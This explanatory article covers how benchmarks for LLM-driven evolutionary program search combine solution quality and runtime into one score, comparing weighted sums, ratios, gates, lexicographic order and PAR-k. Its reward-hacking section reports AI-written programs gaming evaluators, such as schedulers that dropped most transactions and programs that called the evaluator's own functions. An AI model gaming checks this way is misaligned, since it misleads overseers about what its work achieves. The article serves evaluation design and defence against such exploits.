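# Benchmark scores that combine solution quality with runtime, and how AI-written programs exploit them

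## How programs written by AI are scored on quality and speed

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer programs. Since about 2023, researchers have used them to improve algorithms, such as rules for packing items into bins, assigning jobs to machines, or ordering the transactions in a database. A benchmark for this work has a task, example inputs, and code that runs and scores each program the model writes. Some benchmarks score how good the program's answers are, some score how fast it runs, and others combine both in one number. With a combined score, a program can sometimes gain by getting faster even though its answers get worse.

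### The search loop

A person begins by supplying a starting program, which does the task but may do it badly, and an evaluator. The evaluator is ordinary code. It runs a program on a set of test instances (one instance is one input, for example one list of jobs to schedule) and returns a score. From there the loop needs no human help:

1. The search software takes one or more earlier programs from a database, favouring those with high scores, and places their code in a prompt.
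2. The language model writes a changed version. This new program is a candidate.
3. The evaluator runs the candidate on the test instances and computes its score.
4. The software stores the candidate with its score, so that later prompts can include it.

The cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the person is satisfied with the best program so far. Computer scientists call this an evolutionary search because it resembles breeding. The model writes variations on existing programs, and the software uses their scores to choose which ones to vary next. Anything the person wanted but left out of the evaluator has no effect on which programs the software keeps.

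Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system from which most later work descends, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch kept most of a program fixed and had a language model rewrite a single function, usually the one that decides what to do next. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function in ascending order of score, and the model wrote the next one. A full experiment drew about a million samples from the model. In one mathematical problem, the function ranked vectors for a simple procedure to add to a set in which no three vectors may lie on a line. The search found a set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

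FunSearch's successor, described in *AlphaEvolve* by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), edits whole files, handles programs of up to hundreds of lines, and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. The model may change only the regions of code that the user marks. One result was a short formula for choosing which machine should take a waiting job. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the formula had by then run in Google's data centres for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed chip design, database storage and cache management among the system's uses. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google's cloud customers, and general release followed in July 2026.

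Outside Google, most researchers work with open versions of AlphaEvolve. Asankhaya Sharma introduced one six days after the AlphaEvolve announcement, in *OpenEvolve* (2025), a post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Many of the published examples come from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) named the use of this loop on computer systems, such as databases, networks and schedulers, AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS). A larger follow-up study, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tried OpenEvolve and two similar programs on ten tasks, with 100 iterations per run. Most runs took a few hours and cost less than $30. Other researchers have since adopted several of these tasks as a benchmark for search methods.

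### Three kinds of benchmark

A speed-only benchmark scores correct programs on runtime alone. AlphaEvolve's kernels, the small routines that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips, were scored this way. For one kernel, Novikov and colleagues checked every modified version against the original on random inputs and scored it only on runtime. The check acts as a gate, a condition that a program must meet to get any credit for speed. The best version ran 32 percent faster, and human experts then confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs.

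A time-limit benchmark scores programs on quality and uses runtime only as a limit. In AlphaEvolve's mathematical experiments, each candidate was a search program that received the best construction found so far and a fixed time budget, for instance 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports further work with the same setup. FunSearch similarly discarded any program that exceeded its time or memory limit and scored the others on quality. Under such a rule, a candidate that finishes in 9 seconds scores no higher than one that finds an equally good answer in 900.

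Combined-score benchmarks let both solution quality and runtime vary and combine them into one score. One example is the ADRS load-balancing task, which concerns language models made up of many smaller networks, called experts, spread over a group of processors. Popular experts receive more work than others, so the operator copies them and distributes the copies. A candidate program decides how many copies to make and where to put them. Half of its score is the primary objective, which measures solution quality as the average load per processor divided by the highest load, and equals 1 when the balance is perfect. The other half is a runtime term, which falls as the program takes longer to work out the arrangement.

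Suppose candidate A reaches a balance of 0.66 in 20 milliseconds and candidate B reaches 0.60 in 2 milliseconds. A speed-only benchmark that requires a balance of at least 0.66 rejects B. A time-limit benchmark with a limit of one second ranks A higher. On a combined-score benchmark, either can win depending on the scoring formula, so the task description alone doesn't determine the winner.

### Why one number, and why runtime is in it

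The search software needs a way to rank programs because it chooses, thousands of times, which ones to keep and which to show to the model again. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, calls for a single number that rises whenever the solution improves and is the same each time for the same candidate. Pass-or-fail scores rank programs poorly. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* warns that they leave many candidates tied, so the search has no direction to move in. A composite score rarely produces ties. If two candidates balance the load equally well, the faster one scores higher.

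The software can instead keep the measures separate by storing a Pareto frontier, the set of programs that no other program matches or beats on every measure while being strictly better on at least one. *EvoRank* (2026) describes a system for ordering search results that does this with three objectives and uses a single number only to break ties. AlphaEvolve can also store a frontier. But the frontier becomes unhelpful as measures are added, because almost every program is then unbeaten on something, and Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* advises using no more than three to five. The same guide notes that weighted sums are easier to reason about and debug. Keeping the measures separate also mostly postpones the choice among programs, since an operator who wants to install one scheduler must still pick it from the frontier. Cheng and colleagues chose a composite score for load balancing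 and admit that they struggled over how to weigh balance against runtime.

Runtime belongs in the score because many of these algorithms use up the resource they exist to save. Another ADRS task concerns a table whose rows go one by one to a language model. If neighbouring rows begin with the same text, the model can reuse earlier computation, so a candidate reorders the table to make such repeats common. Take a job that would need 100 seconds of model time. A thorough reordering that saves 30 seconds but takes 40 to compute leaves the user 10 seconds worse off. A cruder one that saves 28 seconds and takes 5 leaves the user 23 seconds better off, although a score for quality alone would rank it second. (The figures are invented, but the worry is real: the task's stated goal includes keeping the reordering short compared with the model's own running time.)

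A load balancer repeats its calculation whenever the pattern of demand shifts. The open-source program that the search started from took 693 milliseconds on average to reach a balance of 0.66. A private version from an AI company reached the same balance in 19.5 milliseconds, and the best evolved program did so in 1.51 milliseconds. A benchmark that measured only balance would have given all three the same score, although for an operator the whole improvement is in speed.

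### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without accomplishing the intended task. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) connects it with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can lose its value once people make it a target. Complaints about composite scores often conflate three problems that need different fixes.

The mildest case is a trade-off that the formula permits but the designer dislikes. When OpenEvolve worked on table reordering, it had found a faster method by iteration 32, but that method grouped the rows less accurately. Later iterations recovered the accuracy. Had the search ended at iteration 32, the verdict on that program would have depended on how heavily the formula weighted speed. Such a program does the whole task and breaks no rule, so it hardly counts as reward hacking in the strict sense. A designer who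 objects to it has to change the formula.

A candidate can also overfit the test cases, doing well on the instances the evaluator uses and badly on others. In one ADRS task, a policy must rent cheap cloud machines, which the provider may withdraw at any moment, and still finish each job by its deadline. When Cheng and colleagues evaluated candidates on only one pattern of machine availability, the resulting policies did worse on unseen workloads. This can happen even with a sound scoring formula if the sample of test instances is too narrow. The usual check is to run the winning program on held-out instances, which are not used in the search. Novikov and colleagues set aside half of their collected input shapes for this purpose when they tuned a kernel.

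The most serious problem is that a candidate can receive credit the evaluator should have refused. Sometimes a check is missing. The evaluator for the ADRS transaction-scheduling task did not check that every transaction was scheduled, and programs that left out most of them passed. Cheng and colleagues rightly argue that systems tasks suit automated search partly because solutions are easy to verify, for instance by checking that a load balancer schedules every task, but someone still has to write the check. In other cases the candidate interferes with the scoring. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) found programs on Cloudcast, a task about transferring data cheaply between cloud providers, that located the evaluator's own functions while running and tried to use them to compare possible answers, instead of planning the transfers from the information supplied, as the task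 intended.

The task's requirements determine whether a program has made a trade-off or committed a breach, which is a reason to write them down before the search starts. Refusing many jobs is a trade-off if a scheduler may refuse them for a penalty, but refusing even one is a breach if it must place every job, and the program should then get no credit for the time it saves. Google Cloud tells users to make correctness a pass/fail check separate from the score, so that a wrong program fails however fast it is, and describes this as the primary defence against gaming.

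### Why search makes a flaw matter more

An ordinary benchmark averages over many answers, so an exploit that appears in one run out of twenty usually shifts the result only a little. An evolutionary search reports the best candidate it found, so a single exploit can become the result. *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by testing three search methods on five tasks, three of them from ADRS. Each method had 40 independent runs of 200 candidates on each task, or 8,000 candidates per task. On transaction scheduling, the best program from one method scored 21,277, about four times the best earlier result, by scheduling only one of the 100 transactions in each workload.

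Only 2 of that method's 40 runs contained the exploit, so a researcher who picked one of the 40 at random would have had a 5 percent chance of getting it. The chance rises to 44 percent for the best of ten runs and 76 percent for the best of twenty, and for the best of all forty it is certain. More searching therefore made a false result more likely, when it should have made the result more trustworthy.

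When the search finds a high-scoring exploit by chance, selection spreads it, because the exploit enters the database, later prompts display it as an example of success, and the model writes variants of it. In a second study, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found the same exploit in all 69 of the highest-scoring distinct programs from the worst transaction-scheduling run. More than a third of the run's candidates scored at that level. Removing the winning program afterwards does little good in such a run, because the runner-up and dozens of programs behind it have the same fault.

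## Ways to turn quality and runtime into one number

The formula that combines quality and runtime partly determines whether a fast but useless program can rank at the top of a search. Designers can choose from several formulas, which can rank the same programs differently. Four invented programs, with quality scored from 0 to 1, show the differences.

| Program | Quality | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
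| A | 0.90 | 10 s |
| B | 0.88 | 1 s |
| C | 0.60 | 0.1 s |
| D | 0.00 | 0.001 s |

A gives the best answers but is slow. B comes within 0.02 of A's quality in a tenth of the time. C is quick but mediocre, and D returns a useless answer almost immediately.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each measure by a fixed weight and adds the results. A simple runtime term is 1/(1 + t), where t is the runtime in seconds. It equals 0.5 for a program that takes one second and approaches 1 as the runtime approaches zero. The score is then

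score = w₁ × quality + w₂ × 1/(1 + t)

With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, B scores 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.861. With equal weights, it scores 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.69.

| Program | Runtime term | Score at 0.95/0.05 | Score at 0.5/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0909 | 0.8595 | 0.4955 |
| B | 0.5000 | **0.8610** | 0.6900 |
| C | 0.9091 | 0.6155 | **0.7545** |
| D | 0.9990 | 0.0500 | 0.4995 |

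The first pair of weights puts B slightly ahead of A. Equal weights put C first and also put D above A, although D's answers are worthless. In a sum, a high value on one term can make up for a zero on the other. D loses the quality half of the score but keeps nearly all of the runtime half, and only different weights would keep it from ranking above A.

The ADRS table-reordering task gives solution quality far more weight than runtime. According to *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026), its score is 0.95 times the hit rate (how much earlier computation the language model can reuse), averaged over five datasets, plus 0.05 times a normalised runtime bonus capped at 12 seconds. Despite the small weight on runtime, Cheng and colleagues obtained a program that had about the same hit rate as the best published method and ran three to four times faster.

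### Ratios and products

Dividing quality by runtime gives 0.90/10 = 0.09 for A, 0.88/1 = 0.88 for B, 0.60/0.1 = 6 for C and 0/0.001 = 0 for D, which comes last. C wins because it runs ten times as fast as B, which multiplies its score by ten, while its lower quality reduces the score by only about a third.

A product works the same way with more factors. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, used one in a 2026 contest for kernels that run a language model on its own chips:

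score = accuracy × latency reduction × throughput increase × (1 + coverage)

The score is the product of accuracy, a latency factor, a throughput factor and one plus coverage. Accuracy is 1 if the output matches the reference within a tolerance and 0 if it doesn't. The latency factor is the reference program's wait for the first piece of text divided by the entry's, and the throughput factor is the amount of text the entry produces per second divided by the amount the reference produces. Coverage is the share of the model's arithmetic that runs in AWS's kernel language. An entry with a tenth of the reference's latency, twice its throughput and 85 percent coverage scores 1 × 10 × 2 × 1.85 = 37. Because each factor is a ratio, nobody has to decide how many milliseconds equal one unit of throughput. Halving the latency doubles the score, whatever the starting latency.

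Google Cloud nevertheless tells AlphaEvolve users to prefer sums to ratios such as A/(L × M), which it calls "numerically unstable". It adds that multiplicative scores can react too strongly to small changes in the denominator.

The four programs partly support this. If timing noise makes C look a hundredth of a second faster than it is, its ratio jumps from 6.00 to 6.67, while its equal-weight sum rises by only 0.004. The ratio jumps because its denominator is close to zero, which a designer can avoid without giving up multiplication. If C's score is quality times 1/(1 + t), the same error moves it from 0.545 to 0.550. Taking the logarithm of A/(L × M) also turns it into a sum, log A − log L − log M, which ranks all programs with positive values in the same order, so a search that used only the order of the scores would run identically on either. The instability matters when the size of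 a score counts, for instance when an evaluator averages scores over instances.

Sums also have a scale problem, which is why Google Cloud tells users to rescale each measure before adding. With equal weights on quality and unscaled runtime in seconds, A scores 0.45 − 5 = −4.55, B scores 0.44 − 0.5 = −0.06, and D scores about −0.0005, so D, the useless program, beats both good ones. Exponents let a designer weight each measure separately in a product, so Google's other argument for sums, that they allow separate weights, isn't decisive either.

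A product also gives a zero score to anything with zero quality, an advantage the advice leaves out. This offers little protection when the score is quality divided by runtime. If D had a quality of 0.001, its ratio would be 0.001/0.001 = 1, ahead of B. With 1/(1 + t) as the runtime factor, D would score about 0.001 and stay last. That version avoids both the instability and high scores for useless programs, though it still ranks C (0.545) above B (0.44).

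### A quality gate, then speed

A designer who would never accept C's answers can say so directly, with a gate:

score = baseline runtime / runtime, if quality is at least the threshold; otherwise 0

With a threshold of 0.85 and a baseline of 10 seconds, A scores 1, B scores 10, and C and D score 0, so B wins. If the threshold were 0.89, only A would qualify, and a program with a quality of 0.889 would score 0 no matter how fast it ran.

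*FrontierOR* (2026) sets a condition on each measure. Its 180 tasks come from papers in operations research, the study of problems such as routing vehicles and scheduling machines. A language model reads a description in ordinary prose and writes a program to solve the problem. The yardstick is Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, which gets the same single processor core and the same one-hour limit. On each of 900 large instances the evaluator first checks that the program's answer satisfies every constraint, then computes

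gap = (program's cost − Gurobi's cost) / |Gurobi's cost|

with the sign reversed for problems where more is better. A negative gap means that the program beat Gurobi. The main metric, quality–time efficiency or QTE, is the share of instances on which the answer is valid, the gap is at most 1 percent, and the runtime is no longer than Gurobi's.

The strongest of twelve models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced valid answers on 69 percent of instances. Its answers were valid and within the 1 percent gap on 60 percent of instances, and met the speed requirement too on 39 percent. About a third of the valid answers within the gap were therefore too slow, which a single blended score would have hidden.

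QTE doesn't measure how much time a program saves. On one bin-packing instance, Gurobi took 161.55 seconds to find a 53-bin solution. A program written by GPT-5.6-Sol reached 53 bins in 6.58 seconds and passed, while one written by GPT-5.3-Codex took 306.08 seconds and failed. A program that took 161 seconds would have earned the same credit as the one that took 6.58 seconds.

The time condition is also easier to meet when Gurobi is slow. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Fable 5 came within the 1 percent gap less often than on the full set (53 percent of instances), but its QTE rose from 39 to 51 percent because Gurobi ran close to its time limit on nearly all of them. When reproductions of the source papers' specialised algorithms replace Gurobi as the reference, the model's QTE on the full set drops from 39 to 22 percent, so a QTE figure is hard to interpret without knowing the reference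 program.

Since any threshold is partly arbitrary, FrontierOR recomputed the results with permitted gaps of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first and second at every gap, and even at 10 percent the best QTE was only 42.8 percent. Some models in the middle changed places. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22.3 percent to 23.1 percent at a gap of zero, but led it by 28.4 percent to 27.6 percent at a gap of 10 percent. FrontierOR did not vary the time condition, so these results don't show how the order would change if programs had to be, say, twice as fast as Gurobi.

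FrontierOR uses a graded score for its evolutionary runs, which need finer distinctions than pass or fail. Invalid answers get 0, valid answers with a gap above 1 percent get credit for quality alone, and valid answers within 1 percent also get a bonus for time saved relative to Gurobi. Under a rule like this, an evolutionary run could still build on C to find a better program, but C would get no credit for its speed.

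### Quality first, time to break ties

Lexicographic order ranks programs by quality and uses runtime only to break ties. It puts the four programs in the order A, B, C, D.

The MiniZinc Challenge, a yearly contest for general-purpose constraint solvers, compares solvers in pairs, first by answer quality and then by time. Under the rules published by MiniZinc (2026), each solver meets every other solver on each problem. The better answer earns 1 point and the worse one 0, whatever their runtimes. If the answers are indistinguishable, the two solvers split the point according to time, so a solver that took 1 second against a rival's 10 gets 10/11, or 0.91. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) describes a ranking with more criteria, for solvers that decide whether logical formulas about numbers and other data can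 be true. It ranks solvers first by fewest wrong answers, so a single wrong answer puts a solver below every solver with none. Ties are broken by more correct answers, then less elapsed time, and finally less processor time.

The order works well when quality is counted in whole units, such as problems solved, because ties are then common. With a continuous measure, ties are rare, so runtime almost never affects the score. A would beat B even if it scored only 0.0001 higher and took a week to run. Rounding quality to one decimal place helps, because A and B then both score 0.9 and B wins on time. But a program at 0.849 would then lose to one at 0.851 regardless of speed, because the first rounds to 0.8 and the second to 0.9.

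A weighted sum can rank quality strictly ahead of runtime when quality comes in whole steps. In an example from Google Cloud, a game-playing program's score is the number of matches it won plus w times the fraction of points it won within matches. As long as w is below 1, no number of points can outweigh a match. A runtime term between 0 and 1 could replace the fraction of points.

Strict priority can still seem unreasonable. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, quote a puzzle from the organisers of the 2009 SAT Competition, a contest for programs that determine whether a logical formula can be made true. One solver needs 1,000 seconds for 100 problems, and another solves the same 100 in 100 seconds, but the slower one also solves one more problem. Lexicographic order picks the slower solver. The organisers thought the right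 answer depended on the user.

### A time limit with a penalty for failure

SAT contests now usually settle such cases by charging each failure as a fixed amount of time. In the penalised average runtime, PAR-k, a solved instance counts for the seconds it took and an unsolved one counts for k times the time limit T:

PAR-k = (total time on solved instances + k × T × number unsolved) / number of instances

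A lower score is better. *AutoSAT* (2024), which had language models improve a SAT solver, gives an example with k = 2 and a limit of 100 seconds. The solver finishes one instance in 80 seconds, would need 120 for the second, and returns nothing on the third. These count as 80, 200 and 200, so the PAR-2 score is their average, 160. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) uses the same formula. The SAT Competition does too, but it sums the times instead of averaging them, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Its main track for 2026 has a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance, and its *Competition Tracks* lists separate awards for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers.

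To score the four programs this way, we treat quality as the share of instances solved and runtime as the time taken on each solved instance. With a limit of 100 seconds, A's PAR-2 is 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 200 = 29.

| Program | PAR-1 | PAR-2 | PAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.00 | 29.00 | **109.00** |
| B | **12.88** | **24.88** | 120.88 |
| C | 40.06 | 80.06 | 400.06 |
| D | 100.00 | 200.00 | 1,000.00 |

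D is last in every column because a failure gets the same penalty whether it is fast or slow. A solves two more instances in every hundred than B but is slower on the rest, so it beats B only when the penalty for a failure exceeds 406 seconds. Under PAR-2, that happens at any time limit above 203 seconds. An organiser who raises the limit to give solvers more time therefore also increases the penalty for failing.

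Changing the penalty factor doesn't always change the order. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compared its methods under PAR-1, PAR-2 and PAR-10 with a 300-second limit and found the same order each time. This check is easy to run on any benchmark. Graham and colleagues object that the penalty factor is arbitrary, and point out that a solver's penalised time can fall when the limit goes up. For example, AutoSAT's second instance counts as 200 seconds with a limit of 100 seconds, but would count as 120 with a limit of 150.

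The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), for problems built from yes-or-no decisions, shows how much the choice between these two forms can matter. It switched its main rankings from lexicographic order to PAR-2. In the optimisation track, which had 585 instances and a one-hour limit for each, a solver that finished 348 instances came second and one that finished 354 came sixth. Each unsolved instance added 7,200 seconds to a solver's total, so the six extra solutions saved the sixth-placed solver 43,200 seconds. But according to the competition's results, it averaged about 703 seconds on the instances it solved, against 149 for its rival, so its total time on solved instances was some 197,000 seconds higher. Under lexicographic order, it would have come second and its rival fourth.

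People also build their solvers to suit the score. The contest covered in *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (2023) ranked entries by the number of instances solved, and the report recalculated the results with PAR-2. One solver, Drifters, dropped in the ranking because it spent 100 seconds preparing for every instance. The report notes that Drifters would have worked differently had the contest used PAR-2. So rescoring old runs with a new formula doesn't show what results a contest using that formula would have produced. The same must hold for an evolutionary search, which optimizes for its score much more strongly than a human team does.

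### Converting both into seconds

Sometimes quality is itself worth a definite amount of time. Suppose the four programs each prepare a job that takes 100 seconds without preparation, and quality is the fraction of that time they save. The user then waits for the preparation plus whatever remains of the job:

total time = t + 100 × (1 − quality)

The total is 10 + 10 = 20 seconds for A, 1 + 12 = 13 for B, 0.1 + 40 = 40.1 for C, and 100.001 for D, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. B is therefore the best. For a job of 1,000 seconds, A is the best, with a total of 110 seconds to B's 121. The two tie when the job takes 450 seconds. The length of the job determines how much a point of quality is worth, so no one has to choose a weight.

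A competition on expert placement, the load-balancing problem from the ADRS tasks, scores its entries like this. Better balance shortens the computation, but moving an expert as demand changes means copying it between processors. MoE competition's *Competition Context* (MoE stands for mixture of experts) gives the formula:

modelled time = 60 × load ratio + moves × 88,080,384 / 900,000,000,000

The load ratio is the busiest processor's load divided by the average load, so 1 means perfect balance. Sixty seconds is the assumed computing time at perfect balance. The large numbers are an expert's size in bytes and the connection's speed in bytes per second, so moving one expert takes about 0.0001 seconds. Lowering the load ratio by 0.01 saves 0.6 seconds, the time needed for roughly 6,100 moves.

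An entry's score on each case is 100 times the baseline's modelled time divided by the entry's modelled time. The baseline is a balancing program from the AI company DeepSeek. If the baseline has a load ratio of 1.5 and makes 20,000 moves, its time is 90 + 1.96 = 91.96 seconds. An entry that lowers the ratio to 1.4 with 60,000 moves takes 84 + 5.87 = 89.87 seconds and scores 102.3, because the lower ratio saves 6 seconds and the extra moves add only 3.91. The evaluator also requires every expert to appear at least once in each layer that an entry rearranges, according to the MoE competition's *Simulator And Reference Submissions*, so an entry can't cut its load by leaving experts out.

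This is the most defensible of the forms, provided that the constants describe the real system. The 60-second computation time matters most. If the computation took 6 seconds, each move would count ten times as much relative to balance, and the entry above would lose to the baseline, 14.27 seconds to 10.96. The formula also leaves out the balancing program's own runtime, so a slow program and a fast one score the same if they produce the same placement. In the ADRS version, that runtime makes up half the score.

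### Keeping the two numbers apart

Graham and colleagues give a theoretical reason to believe that some single number always exists. They prove that anyone whose preferences among algorithms meet six conditions ranks algorithms by the average of some score. One condition is that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. With quality included, the score of an answer is a probability. To score A's result (0.90 after 10 seconds), the user compares getting it for certain with a gamble that yields either the best possible answer at once or only the default answer after the whole time limit. A's score is the probability of winning at which the user finds the two options equally good.

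But the theorem does not specify the function. A user with an overnight job and one with an impatient customer can both satisfy the conditions and still rank A and B in opposite orders. Graham and colleagues say that extending the theory to quality adds little, because the extension has to assume that a trade-off between runtime and quality already exists.

When a benchmark serves many users, it makes sense to publish both numbers and let them choose. The MoE competition lists load ratio and moves beside its composite score. FrontierOR adds separate averages for quality and time. These show, as QTE can't, that on instances where both models' programs gave valid answers, Claude Fable 5's had better quality than Claude Opus 4.6's but took longer. The organiser of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition said that the results "cannot be reduced to a simple ranking".

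A Pareto frontier also keeps compromises that a weighted sum can never pick. A program F with quality 0.70 and a runtime of 0.43 seconds would be on the frontier, because no other program is at least as good on both measures. Yet under a weighted sum with the runtime term 1/(1 + t), either B or C beats F at every pair of weights. A gate at 0.65 would rank F first.

The frontier gives a search little basis for choosing among programs, though. A, B, C and D are all on it because each gives up some quality for a shorter runtime, even though D's answers are worthless. According to Google Cloud, if the evaluator returns several scores, AlphaEvolve keeps the best program on each score and draws parents from among those programs. If runtime were one of the scores, D would be the best program on that score and the model would receive its code as an example to build on, so a correctness gate has to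 come first here too.

Google Cloud describes another way to map the frontier, by fixing one measure as a constraint, optimising the other, and repeating this at several levels of the constraint. Searching for the fastest program with a quality of at least 0.5, then 0.85, then 0.89 returns C, B and A in turn, and never D. Each search ranks the programs that meet its quality minimum by runtime alone, but the method takes three searches instead of one.

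## What the weights mean and how they are chosen

The influence of runtime on a weighted sum depends on its weight, on how much quality and runtime each vary between programs, and on how the formula turns seconds into a runtime term. Weights of 0.95 on quality and 0.05 on runtime therefore don't necessarily make runtime unimportant. A designer can judge a pair of weights most easily by working out which trades between quality and runtime they allow.

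### The exchange rate

Write the score as

S = w × q + (1 − w) × s

where q is quality, s is a runtime term that rises as the program gets faster, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a change to the program lowers its quality by d and raises its runtime term by a. The score then changes by (1 − w) × a − w × d, which is zero when

d = a × (1 − w)/w

If w is the weight on quality, a rise in the runtime term makes up for a loss in quality (1 − w)/w times as large. With equal weights, this factor is 1, so a rise of 0.1 in the runtime term makes up for a loss of 0.1 in quality. With w = 0.95, it is about 0.053, so the same rise makes up for a loss of only about 0.005.

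The amount of quality that offsets a second of runtime also depends on the runtime term. If s = 1/(1 + t), a small saving in time raises s at a rate of 1/(1 + t)² per second. With equal weights, that saving is equivalent to 0.25 of quality per second for a program that takes one second, but only 0.008 per second for one that takes ten.

The same algebra shows when a fast, poor program beats a slow, good one:

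(1 − w) × advantage in the runtime term > w × deficit in quality

This holds whenever w is below a/(a + d). For the four invented programs of the previous section (A with quality 0.90 in 10 seconds, B with 0.88 in 1 second, C with 0.60 in 0.1 seconds, and the worthless D in 0.001 seconds), the thresholds are:

| Faster program | Slower program | Runtime-term advantage | Quality deficit | Faster one wins if w is below |
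|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 0.409 | 0.02 | 0.953 |
| C | B | 0.409 | 0.28 | 0.594 |
| D | A | 0.908 | 0.90 | 0.502 |

B narrowly beat A at a weight of 0.95 because that weight is just under the first threshold. D beat A at equal weights because the weight on quality was slightly below the threshold in the last row.

Because 1/(1 + t) always lies between 0 and 1, speed can never make up for a quality deficit larger than (1 − w)/w. A designer who wants no amount of speed to outweigh a quality loss of more than m can therefore set w to at least 1/(1 + m), which is 0.952 for a loss of 0.05 and 0.98 for a loss of 0.02.

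### Runtime terms without a ceiling

If the runtime term is c/t, where t is the program's runtime and c is a constant, a small enough runtime can outweigh any loss of quality, because c/t grows without limit as t approaches zero. Speed-up has this form, with the baseline program's runtime as c.

With c = 1 second and a quality weight of 0.95, D gets 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 points for its speed, while A scores 0.86 in total. Raising the quality weight to 0.999 still leaves D ahead, 1.0 to 0.90. At 0.9999 A beats D, but another useless program that ran in a hundredth of a millisecond would score 10. Useless programs can be extremely fast because they do no work, so a speed term like this rewards them most.

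A logarithm also has no upper limit, but it distorts the combined score far less. If s is minus the base-10 logarithm of the runtime in seconds, D gets 3 and A gets −1. At a quality weight of 0.95, A then scores 0.805 and D scores 0.15. A useless program would need to finish in less than 10⁻¹⁶ seconds to match A.

### A worked case: reordering a table

The ADRS table-reordering task, usually called LLM-SQL, shows how much these details matter in a real benchmark. In a blog post, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an analyst who has a table of products and reviews and asks a language model, in a separate request for each row, whether the description matches the review. Most of the cost comes from the model reading these requests, as *Prefix-Cache-Aware Data Reordering for LLM-Augmented Database Analytics* explains, so reusing the opening text that neighbouring rows share reduces it.

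The model can reuse text only up to the first difference. If the review comes first, two reviews of the same product share almost nothing, but if the description comes first, the model can reuse the whole description. The quality measure is the prefix hit rate, the fraction of the text that the model can reuse. A candidate may reorder the rows, and the columns separately within each row, but it may not add or remove anything. For n rows and m columns this allows n! × (m!)ⁿ arrangements, or about 2 × 10²⁷ for a table of ten rows and five columns, so no program can try them all.

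The best published method, Greedy Group Recursion (GGR), finds the value that would contribute most to reuse, usually one that is long and common. It moves that value to the front of every row that contains it, splits the table into rows with and without the value, and repeats the process on each part. This gives good hit rates, but GGR is slow because it recounts the values at every step and can recurse deeply.

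OpenEvolve started from GGR and, after 100 iterations, produced a program that does much less counting. According to Cheng and colleagues, it counts the values once and reuses the counts, and stops splitting once a part of the table is small enough. Within a part, it compares each row with the one before it and puts the matching columns first, starting with the longest values. It also replaces operations from Pandas, a Python library for tables, with faster array operations. The paper reports a threefold speed-up in its text and a 3.9-fold speed-up in its summary table.

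### Three versions of one score

The published descriptions of the LLM-SQL score disagree. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng and colleagues print it as

0.95 × hit rate + 0.05 × 1/(1 + runtime)

and call it an "equally weighted average", which it plainly isn't. The phrase probably survives from *Barbarians at the Gate*, the earlier version of the study, where Cheng and colleagues describe the same task in almost the same words but print weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

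The released task seems to use yet another formula. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SeaEvo*, reproduce the instructions that the task gives the model, which state the score as

0.95 × hit rate + 0.05 × (12 − min(12, runtime))/12

Here the runtime term falls linearly from 1 at zero seconds to 0 at 12 seconds, and stays at 0 for longer runtimes. This is consistent with the capped bonus in *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization*, which uses the ADRS evaluation environment.

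The three versions differ in how much hit rate a time saving is worth. The table gives this exchange rate in points of hit rate, where one point is 0.01.

| Time saved | Weights 0.5/0.5, 1/(1 + t) | Weights 0.95/0.05, 1/(1 + t) | Weights 0.95/0.05, straight line to 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 14 s to 12 s | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| From 10 s to 8 s | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| From 3 s to 1 s | 25 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
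| From 1 s to 0.1 s | 41 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

Under the formula in the later paper, cutting the runtime from 3 seconds to 1 raises the runtime term from 0.25 to 0.5 and the score by 0.0125, as much as a gain of 1.3 points in hit rate would. Under equal weights, the same saving is worth 25 points, so a program could lose almost that much hit rate and still score higher. Of the two formulas with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the later paper's rewards savings most below a second or two, while the straight-line formula rewards every second saved equally, up to the twelfth.

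Both papers describe the search with the same models, number of iterations and turning points (iterations 32, 72 and 97), so they probably report the same run. If the equal weights in the earlier paper guided that run, speed counted 19 times as much relative to hit rate as it does in the later formula. The threefold speed-up would then be weak evidence that a weight of 0.05 is enough to make a search reduce runtime.

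### What can be read from the scores

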